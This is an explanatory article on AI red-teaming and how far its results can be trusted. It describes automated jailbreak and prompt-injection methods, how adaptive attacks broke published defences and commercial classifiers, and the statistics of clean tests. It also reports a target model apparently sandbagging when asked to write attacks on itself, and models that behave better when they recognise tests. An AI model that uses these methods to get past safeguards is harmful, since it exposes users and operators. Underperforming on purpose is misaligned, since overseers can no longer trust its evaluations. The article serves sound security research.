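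Feffer and colleagues tested how much such differences matter. They had a language model rewrite five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers. It rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, to their bodies or property, and to their minds) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed added a request for instructions for making a particular poison.

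This gave 45 sets of instructions. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically. The researchers ran every attack against five target models with published weights. After they removed cases where a model failed to respond properly, 20,812 of the 22,500 results remained. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

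| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples of what to try / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger refusals. The effect of detail depended on the harm and the target. Attacks on GLM-5.2, which had strong safeguards against physical harm, elicited such harm 13.9 per cent of the time with the broad instructions and 5.1 per cent with the narrower ones. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best across the five models, succeeding 22.7 per cent of the time.

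These explanations are less certain than the differences. Only two of the five original texts contained examples, and only two contained definitions, so something else about those texts may have caused the effects. The most detailed level also used just one example for each kind of harm. For autonomy, the example was a request to reproduce a long passage from a novel, so the subject changed along with the level of detail. The attackers were also models, and human testers might respond differently. The researchers did find the same main patterns when they used a stronger commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target.

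In their statistical analysis, a typical change of target model altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by about 1.24. All the factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether an attack succeeded, so instructions do little to predict the outcome of any single attack. But they do affect which failures testers look for. If testers of an email assistant are told only to make it send a message, few will check whether an email can make it hide a bank's fraud warning from its user. If the exercise finds no such failure, that may only be because the instructions didn't lead testers to look for one.

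### How automated attackers search

An automated exercise often gives language models three roles. The attacker writes inputs, the target is the system under test, and the judge decides how close the target's response came to the attack's goal. The exercise then runs a loop:

```
propose:  the attacker writes an attack x
score:    the target runs on x, and the judge rates the result
          (if the attack succeeded, record x and stop)
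select:   keep the most promising attempts so far
update:   the attacker uses them to write the next x
repeat until success or until K attempts have failed
```

For the email assistant, the attacker would write an email and the assistant would process the mailbox. A simple program could act as the judge by checking whether the assistant sent the forbidden message. The attacker would then revise the email based on the result.

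Search methods differ mainly in which attempts they keep and how they revise them. In PAIR, which Feffer and colleagues used, the attacker rewrites a prompt after seeing the target's reply and its score. The original method allows 20 queries. Tree of Attacks with Pruning develops several branches at once and drops the weak ones. Crescendo begins with an innocent conversation and gradually moves toward the harmful request.

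Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's weights each time an attack scores well, making similar attacks more likely. This training can take a lot of compute, but the trained attacker can then produce strong attempts quickly. It may also learn one trick and repeat it, so some methods reward variety as well as success. Several practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues warned that a large collection of attacks may contain many that differ by only a few words.

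Gradient methods need full access to the model. At each step they estimate which substitutions in the text would most increase the probability of the desired answer, try the best candidates and repeat. The search scores candidates by the model's own probabilities instead of using a judge. The resulting text can look like nonsense to a human because the method selects it only for its effect on the model.

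### Who should learn from a failed attack?

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) splits the update step between a critic, which explains why an attack failed, and a proposer, which writes the next one. Either role can go to the target's own session, which still contains everything the target read and did during the attack, or to a separate session. All roles in each comparison used the same underlying model, so differences in ability between models could not explain the results.

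Researchers attacked agents in simulations of telecoms, office workflows, customer management and programming. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1. The attacker gave the agent a malicious instruction in some tests, which the researchers call direct misuse, and used prompt injection in the others. An attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had caused the harmful result.

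| Critic | Proposer | Direct misuse | Prompt injection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The target's session was the better critic, probably because it contained details that a transcript leaves out. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the session but kept the rest of the history, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. For Opus 4.7, it fell from 42 to 25 per cent under direct misuse.

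The same session was poor at proposing attacks. When it had to write the next attack, refusals rose from 13.9 to 47.8 per cent of tasks. Refusals explain only part of the decline in attack success. In one set-up with GPT-5.1, the session refused 3.6 per cent of tasks, yet success under direct misuse fell from 85.5 to 60.6 per cent. The session often wrote weaker attacks than its own diagnosis implied were needed. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, but do not claim to know the model's motive. A developer who let the target write its own attacks would have measured a success rate 17 points too low and might have credited the difference to the agent's defences.

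The size of these effects is uncertain. Kang and colleagues report no error bars, and they leave the number of tasks and the attack budget to supplementary files. Their appendix prints identical results for telecoms and office workflows, presumably a mistake in at least one table. In a smaller follow-up with GPT-5.5, a target critic with a separate proposer was again the best combination in all four comparisons. But letting the target write the attacks lowered the result by only 2.4 to 10.6 points, and in three of the four comparisons it still did better than using separate sessions for both jobs.

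The method also assumes unusual access to the assistant, since someone who sends it a malicious email can't ask it afterwards why it ignored her. Self-criticism is useful to a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, but it overstates how quickly an outsider would find them.

### Scoring and stopping

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated scoring rule. In the email contest, about 29,000 of the 208,095 distinct attacks made the model use the sending tool, but only about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. The success rate is therefore roughly 14 per cent if an attack only has to make the model use the tool, and 1.4 per cent if it must also evade the defences. The stricter rule suits claims about the product, while the looser one helps developers see how much the product's security depends on the filters.

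Whether testers count attempts or goals can matter even more. Suppose they make 250 attempts on each of 40 versions of an assistant, and break 30 of the versions once each. They have succeeded in 0.3 per cent of their attempts but achieved 75 per cent of their goals, so comparing the success rates of exercises that count differently is of little use. A user who receives one malicious email may care about the smaller number, while the larger one is more relevant to a company whose attackers can keep trying.

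Where possible, the rule for success should depend on something a program can check, such as whether the assistant sent a given word to a given address. Harmful text is harder to score, so exercises often use a judge model. A search will tend to find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses, because it selects whatever scores highly. If a judge wrongly counts 2 per cent of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 such responses is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent. People should therefore check a sample of the supposed successes. Abdelnabi and colleagues, for example, reviewed 200 of the labels a model had given to emails in their collection and agreed with 198.

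Organisers also need a rule for when to stop. The exercises with human testers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Automated exercises may stop after a fixed number of queries, after the first success, or when further attempts bring no improvement. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts have an 18 per cent chance of finding an attack, and 200 have an 87 per cent chance. A test that finds no failure is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers report how much effort they made. Organisers should set the limit beforehand, because otherwise they can stop early when the results look good. An exercise that ends at the first success can refute the claim being tested, but it can't show how many different weaknesses need repair.

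### Reporting, repair and retesting

A useful report describes all these choices and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some researchers publish their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without saying what they told the testers. In the email contest, the published record of each attempt lists the model, the defence, the reading task and which conditions the attack met. A developer can use this to see whether the model resisted an attack or a filter stopped it.

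The organisers then repaired the assistant and invited attackers back. They updated the commercial classifier, rewrote the instructions for the model that looked for injections, and removed the special markers that attackers had imitated. They also blocked close paraphrases of emails from the first round, so participants would have to find new attacks.

A retest should replay the old attacks to see whether the repair worked, and also let people search for new ones. The second round of the contest produced fewer successful attacks than the first, but this alone doesn't show that the repairs worked, because the second round lasted five weeks instead of eight, attracted fewer new participants and omitted the two tasks in which the assistant searched the mailbox. To measure the effect of a repair, organisers would have to keep the tasks and the attackers' budget the same between rounds.

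Exercises may need repeating even when no flaws have been fixed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a success rate from one session may not recur in the next, and they recommend averaging over several runs. They also advise testing again whenever the structure of an application changes. For example, an email assistant that gains access to its user's calendar gives attackers new goals that the earlier exercise did not cover.

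### One name for many practices

A company can say it has "red-teamed" its assistant after running 500 stored prompts overnight, or after paying specialists to attack it for two weeks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automation has blurred the line between red-teaming and benchmarking, which gives every system the same fixed test. *Organization Matters* (2025) finds that the lines separating red-teaming from auditing and content moderation are also unclear. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and repeats the concern that some exercises are mainly for show.

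Practitioners also define red-teaming differently. Of the 22 whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 described it as a search through a vast space of possible prompts and judged it by attack success and coverage. The other two treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text and measured how well the results matched labels people had assigned in advance. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, although an attacker may need a whole conversation. Fifteen were doctoral students, so the split between these views may be different in company teams.

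This dispute is about more than words because readers cannot always find out what a team did. *Organization Matters* criticises the lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards. In 2024 an earlier group led by Feffer proposed a set of questions for organisers to answer about their design. Feffer and colleagues now want every report to disclose at least the main features of the instructions, including their length, examples, definitions of harm and limits on the testers. Organisers who fear that the full text would help attackers could still publish this description.

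Such a standard would make exercises easier to interpret without requiring them all to use the same method. Standardising the attacks would be riskier, because developers could train their systems to resist the official list. Existing tests for prompt injection typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, failed against fewer than 5 per cent of the attacks in such tests, but against 32 per cent of those that Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed from their contest.

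## Do safeguards that pass standard tests survive attackers who adapt?

The contest attacks used against Meta SecAlign were static, meaning that they came from a fixed collection made before anyone knew which defence it would test. Another group of researchers developed adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defence, and succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96 per cent of their scenarios.

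Static tests overstate a defence's strength because its builder has usually seen the attacks. Public collections are easy to download, and developers use them to train models, write filters and check their progress. Suppose a collection contains 500 attacks, half of which order the model to ignore its instructions and half of which imitate a system message. A filter that learns to recognise these two tricks will block all 500. An attacker who presents the harmful action as a routine company procedure uses neither trick, so the filter's perfect score doesn't show whether it would stop her. Collections also go out of date, because they contain prompts that worked on older models and developers have since had time to block them.

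### The precedent of altered images

Image-recognition programs can mistake one object for another after someone changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Many researchers published defences against such changes, and others kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images.

A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why some of these defences had looked strong. The standard attack calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the program's answer. Those defences made this calculation fail, but images that fooled the program still existed, and an attacker could find them by estimating the gradient another way.

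Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers neglected these lessons when they turned to language models. Many now test defences on stored prompts, or run a general-purpose attack with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. Stronger testing is also harder than it was for images. An algorithm that used little compute could break most image defences better than any person, but experts still find attacks on language models that algorithms miss. GCG, a well-known gradient attack, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of only 20 tokens (word fragments).

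In an earlier study of AI agents, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection. Their adaptive attacks bypassed all eight, with success rates above 50 per cent.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose employers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published or commercial defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in earlier tests. The researchers drew on four families of attacks and chose those that seemed most likely to work against each defence.

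The researchers used four kinds of attack. Three were automated, and each repeated a loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. They used the first kind, gradient attacks, against only one defence because such attacks are still unreliable on text. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, a model without safety training read the methods section of the paper describing the defence, made five attempts per session, and learned from the results of many sessions. In the search attacks, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The human attacks came from an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, where more than 500 entrants could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it processed their text.

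Three of the defences work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks text with special delimiters so that the model can tell trusted instructions from untrusted material, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the search succeeded in at least 95 per cent of scenarios. Many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step required to complete the user's task. Repeating the request doesn't help against this, because the assistant carries out the malicious action as part of following the request. The third defence, RPO, uses an optimised prompt to block jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning beat it 98 per cent of the time and the gradient attack 96 per cent.

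Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks: Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, in every test. They conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise to new ones. In image recognition, the training that did bring meaningful robustness generated new attacks against the model as it learned, but it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

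Four more safeguards are separate filters that look for injected instructions. The search attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the attacker succeeded in at least 90 per cent of scenarios against three of the filters and in 71 per cent against the fourth, PIGuard. The successful texts often resembled ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes. Adding PIGuard already reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

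The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel hides a key in a test prompt and checks whether a model can still repeat the key after reading the suspicious text. The attackers redefined the terms of the user's task in a way that left the model able to repeat the key.

MELON runs the assistant twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an instruction in the material. The attacker responded by adding a line telling the assistant to ignore the instruction if it was only summarising. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search beat MELON in 76 per cent of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95 per cent when the attacker did. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage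 points, which is some protection but not much to rely on.

### What the static scores missed

The next table gives results for 80 scenarios in which an assistant handles email, travel or office messages. Each cell shows the success rate of one standard injection template, then that of the adaptive search.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
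| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The much-quoted rise in attack success against Spotlighting, from about 1 per cent to above 95 per cent, can mislead. The success rate for static attacks was 1 per cent only on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist stored attacks. On Gemini it was 28 per cent, hardly better than the 30 per cent with no defence.

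GPT-5 Mini is more worrying because the search succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios, although the template never worked. A developer relying on the template test would have concluded that the model needed no extra defence. Some of the added defences did help here. Spotlighting, for example, reduced the search's success rate to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

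The two figures in each cell reflect different numbers of attempts as well as adaptation. The template got one attempt per scenario, while the search could make hundreds. Successful searches usually needed far fewer, with a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the combination of model and defence.

Contest participants, taken together, did even better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the contest covered, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one participant succeeded in every one, though this compares a single search with many people. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

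The contest also measured success per attempt, which makes some defences look better. In one task, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.4 per cent when MELON protected it, though a persistent attacker would probably still get through.

Nasr and colleagues left out one important class of defence. In systems such as CaMeL, the assistant plans which tools to use before it reads any outside text, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the plan. This would have made attacks fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, the assistant also can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what the email says. This approach is close to Yudkowsky's advice to remove an assumption instead of blocking attacks one by one, since the defence no longer needs the model to recognise a malicious instruction. The 12 failures are strong evidence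 against relying on a model or filter to recognise bad text, but they don't show that every defence will fail.

### One attempt or fifteen

Jain, Hartmann and Li presented *Adaptive Adversaries* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can change its approach after reading each reply. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time in the first round, compared with 8.3 to 19.0 per cent over all 15 rounds.

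Some of this increase could come from repetition alone. Fifteen independent attempts that each work 1 per cent of the time would produce at least one success about 14 per cent of the time. Isolating the effect of adapting would require comparing the 15 rounds with 15 independent attempts. Developers face the same practical problem either way, because real attackers can both repeat and adapt. The defending model also had no memory of earlier rounds, so it couldn't treat repeated attempts as a warning sign.

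The benchmark also shows that a model's vulnerability in a particular use can differ greatly from its average. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3 per cent) and GPT-5.4 (11.1 per cent), but in one scenario they succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Opus and only 7 per cent against GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of the attacks that the three would find.

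### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke came from research papers. Developers of the leading commercial models have spent more on their safeguards. Some of these safeguards have withstood long periods of attack, though the criterion for "withstood" varies from test to test.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that check a user's input and the model's output for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the "constitution". Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for success (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it.

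Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. This is a sensible target because a novice trying to make a weapon would need correct answers to many questions and couldn't easily tell when the model was wrong. Participants had to get answers to ten questions, and no one got all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, the best result was six out of ten. Participants therefore extracted some harmful information but didn't find a universal jailbreak. This version of the filters would have been hard to sell, because it refused far more requests than later versions did.

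One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had detected a problem, and they did not count it against the classifiers. That is a fair judgement of the classifiers, but the jailbreak would have been just as useful to an attacker.

Later attackers did better. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a system with the original design and found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. A weakness was serious if one method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four methods got answers to all eight in this much detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the model then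 put back together. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words that made sense only to someone who had seen the question.

Anthropic responded with a filter that reads the question and answer together. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, less than half the previous rate. With so few discoveries, the drop could be due to chance. If both systems were equally weak, the new one would account for two or fewer of the 15 total discoveries about a quarter of the time.

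In an intermediate version, a lightweight filter selected suspicious conversations for a stronger filter to check. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak that produced full detail, but experts outside the programme found some with automated tools and considerable effort. The final version added a check on the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of attack, no method drew answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's. This standard was easier for the safeguard to meet than the one in the first test, where an attack would have counted as successful with even half the detail.

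A month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) described an automated attack that got past constitutional classifiers for $330 and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 for $210.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, such as giving the model a persona or encoding the request. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

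They tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Combinations that worked on at least half the requests in a subject moved on to 24 new requests, and those that passed that round moved on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests for one subject.

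| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

None of 1,500 fixed combinations reached the 75 per cent threshold against Claude or GPT in any subject, but a combination that worked on half of the 72 chemical requests would not have counted. The researchers also excluded every attack that changes in response to the target's answers. They explain that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress, but would have cost too much to run across so many requests. The excluded attacks include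 the one that beat constitutional classifiers for $330.

The $14,000 figure is therefore a statistical lower bound on spending only for an attacker who works through combinations like these with FAR.AI's tools. Someone with a better method might pay much less. The attack on constitutional classifiers predates the models on the leaderboard, so its price doesn't apply to those models.

Scoring errors also make a result of zero harder to interpret. A human check of 600 responses found that the automated scorer had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. If it missed them at random, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76 per cent, barely above the threshold. In biology, where the scorer missed a third, the same jailbreak would score about 67 per cent and fall below the threshold. This may partly explain the surprising finding that none of the four models had a universal jailbreak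 in biology. It can't fully explain it, because the same test found ten in biology for the older Grok 4.3. The scorer may mostly miss vague answers, which the best jailbreaks would rarely produce.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject, but the technical report doesn't support this. It gives $58 as the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one subject, and it reports none for Grok in biology. The four companies' results still differed greatly under the same attacks, and Timm and colleagues say the weaker two could close the gap with methods that competitors already use.

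Those methods include using several layers of filters, which Timm and colleagues credit for the strongest results. Static tests can also make layered filters seem safer than they are. In 2025 another FAR.AI team attacked a layered system one layer at a time and succeeded in 71 per cent of its scenarios, whereas conventional attacks had succeeded in none.

### Limits, bans and monitoring

All these studies gave attackers advantages that criminals may lack. Nasr and colleagues let the search attacker see a filter's confidence score, and nobody banned the contest's participants for trying too often. A company can limit how many requests a customer makes, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The automated attack on constitutional classifiers needed 660,000 queries. If the company blocked half of those queries and closed each account after 100 blocked requests, the attacker would need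 about 3,300 accounts. The leaderboard's announcement likewise describes how an attacker may give up or attract attention before finding a way in.

Nasr and colleagues removed such limits on purpose, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Following Kerckhoffs, they assume that the attacker knows the design. They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, so that a defence can't do well just because the test was weak. They point out that breaking a modern cipher would take more computing power than anyone has, so a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors is not comparably secure. They still think filters are worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

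Their reason is good for research papers, which usually claim that the defence itself stops attacks. A company makes claims about its whole service, so it may fairly count monitoring as part of the protection. But then it also has to test the monitoring against people who use many accounts or space out their attempts. Monitoring would probably do little against the search attacks on email assistants, most of which succeeded within about a hundred queries. An attacker could practise on her own account with the same product and then send her victim a single email.

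Slowing attacks down is useful when someone is monitoring for them, because a longer attack gives the company more failed attempts to notice. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has examined. But the time it needed to find one rose from ten minutes to seven hours between some models released six months apart.

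Companies lose this advantage when they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model privately. FAR.AI tested one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026, and attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every subject. A public jailbreak written for the previous version worked unchanged. Static attacks were enough to expose this weakness. The leaderboard's researchers later used a jailbroken copy of the model to write many of their harmful test requests. An attacker banned by one company could run the same model on her own computers, with no limit on her attempts.

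## What can a red-team result prove?

A reproducible failure proves that a system can fail in that way. If one email repeatedly makes an assistant send an unrequested message, the claim that no email can do so is false. The result doesn't show how often such emails occur or how much harm they would do. A null result, in which testers find no failure, proves less. It can put an upper limit on how often the assistant is likely to fail under the conditions of the test, but it can't show that no such email exists.

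### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a chance *p* of failing on any one trial, and testers run *n* independent trials without a failure. They can then calculate the largest *p* that is reasonably compatible with this result.

```
chance of n clean trials:         (1 − p)^n
set it equal to 5 per cent:       (1 − p)^n = 0.05
take logarithms:                  n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so:  p ≈ 3/n
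```

If *n* trials produce no failures, the statistical rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95 per cent upper bound on the true failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1 per cent. If people then use the system 10 million times, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures. The true number may also be zero, since 3/*n* is an upper limit and not an estimate.

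If each try has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 5,000 tries has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A red team could therefore fail in all 3,000 of its trials and still miss a weakness that a persistent attacker would almost certainly find. Automated attacks can make far more than 5,000 tries. The one on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers made 660,000 queries.

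The attacker's best approach depends on where the 0.1 per cent success rate comes from. If every harmful request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working each time he sends it, he can send the same one repeatedly. If instead one request in a thousand always works and the others never do, repeating a randomly chosen request 5,000 times would succeed only 0.1 per cent of the time, and he would have to try 5,000 different requests to get back to a 99 per cent chance of success.

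### When a clean test is strong evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to work out how much a clean test should change anyone's mind, which the rule of three doesn't settle. The ratio is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check it themselves.

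Kaur's main examples compare an unsafe model with an acceptable one that fails half as often. The table applies this comparison to 520 clean trials, matching the number of requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The fourth column assumes the tester initially thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable.

| Failure rate if unsafe | Failure rate if acceptable | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Probability that the model is unsafe | Clean trials needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
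|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

Passing a test is strong evidence of safety when an unsafe model would probably have failed it. In 520 trials, a model that fails 1 per cent of the time should fail about five times, so seeing no failures is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower. But a model that fails 0.01 per cent of the time would pass the same test about 95 per cent of the time, so passing is almost no evidence against a failure rate that low.

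How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, she should demand a ratio of 0.01 or less. This takes 915 clean trials if unsafe models fail 1 per cent of the time, but 92,097 if they fail 0.01 per cent of the time. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as a practical limit. For harms rarer than about one in 72,000 trials, a clean test of that size would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by less than half.

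At a failure rate of 1 per cent, Kaur rates a clean result on 520 prompts as 1.4 times stronger evidence than a single observed failure. In this example, an unsafe model should fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times. A single failure, like a clean result, is therefore evidence for the acceptable model, as Kaur notes elsewhere. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean test can outweigh a proven failure when the developer has claimed that the failure is impossible.

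### Tests that break everything

Kaur extends the argument to skilled red teams by replacing the model's failure rate with the success rate of a whole testing procedure. Let *q1* be the chance that the procedure breaks an unsafe model, and *q0* the chance that it breaks an acceptable one.

```
likelihood ratio of n clean results = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n
```

If a campaign would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, an unsafe model is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, times as likely as an acceptable one to survive it. By Kaur's calculation, it would take roughly 4,400 stored prompts to provide as much evidence as one clean campaign if unsafe models fail on one prompt in a thousand. But if the campaign would break 90 per cent of both kinds, the ratio is 1 whether or not the model breaks, so neither result helps testers tell which kind they have. A high attack success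 rate therefore doesn't make a test informative by itself.

These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate *q1*, testers have to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model they already know to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating *q0* is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would also make *q1* too high. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that such recognition has become more common.

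### Are the trials independent?

The formulas assume that trials are independent, and red-team trials often aren't. Many test collections contain families of similar prompts, so a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ measures how similarly the model responds within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a modest ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of roughly 2 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

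Human red-teaming campaigns can lead to a larger error. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, so entering 100 in the formula would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second independent trial would need another expert, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing from the earlier campaign.

Even careful reports can leave it unclear whether a failure rate refers to prompts or responses. For its older model Claude 2, Anthropic took five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced something more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur points out, this supports an estimate of the share of prompts that lead to such a response (between 0.3 and 3.1 per cent). It doesn't give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

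The test prompts must also represent the inputs that matter. Kaur compared two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the collections resemble real attacks. Finding no failures on stored prompts places no limit on failures with other inputs unless there is some reason to think those inputs are similar. Adaptive attackers will look for inputs that differ from the stored prompts, as they did against the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

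### Comparing two success rates

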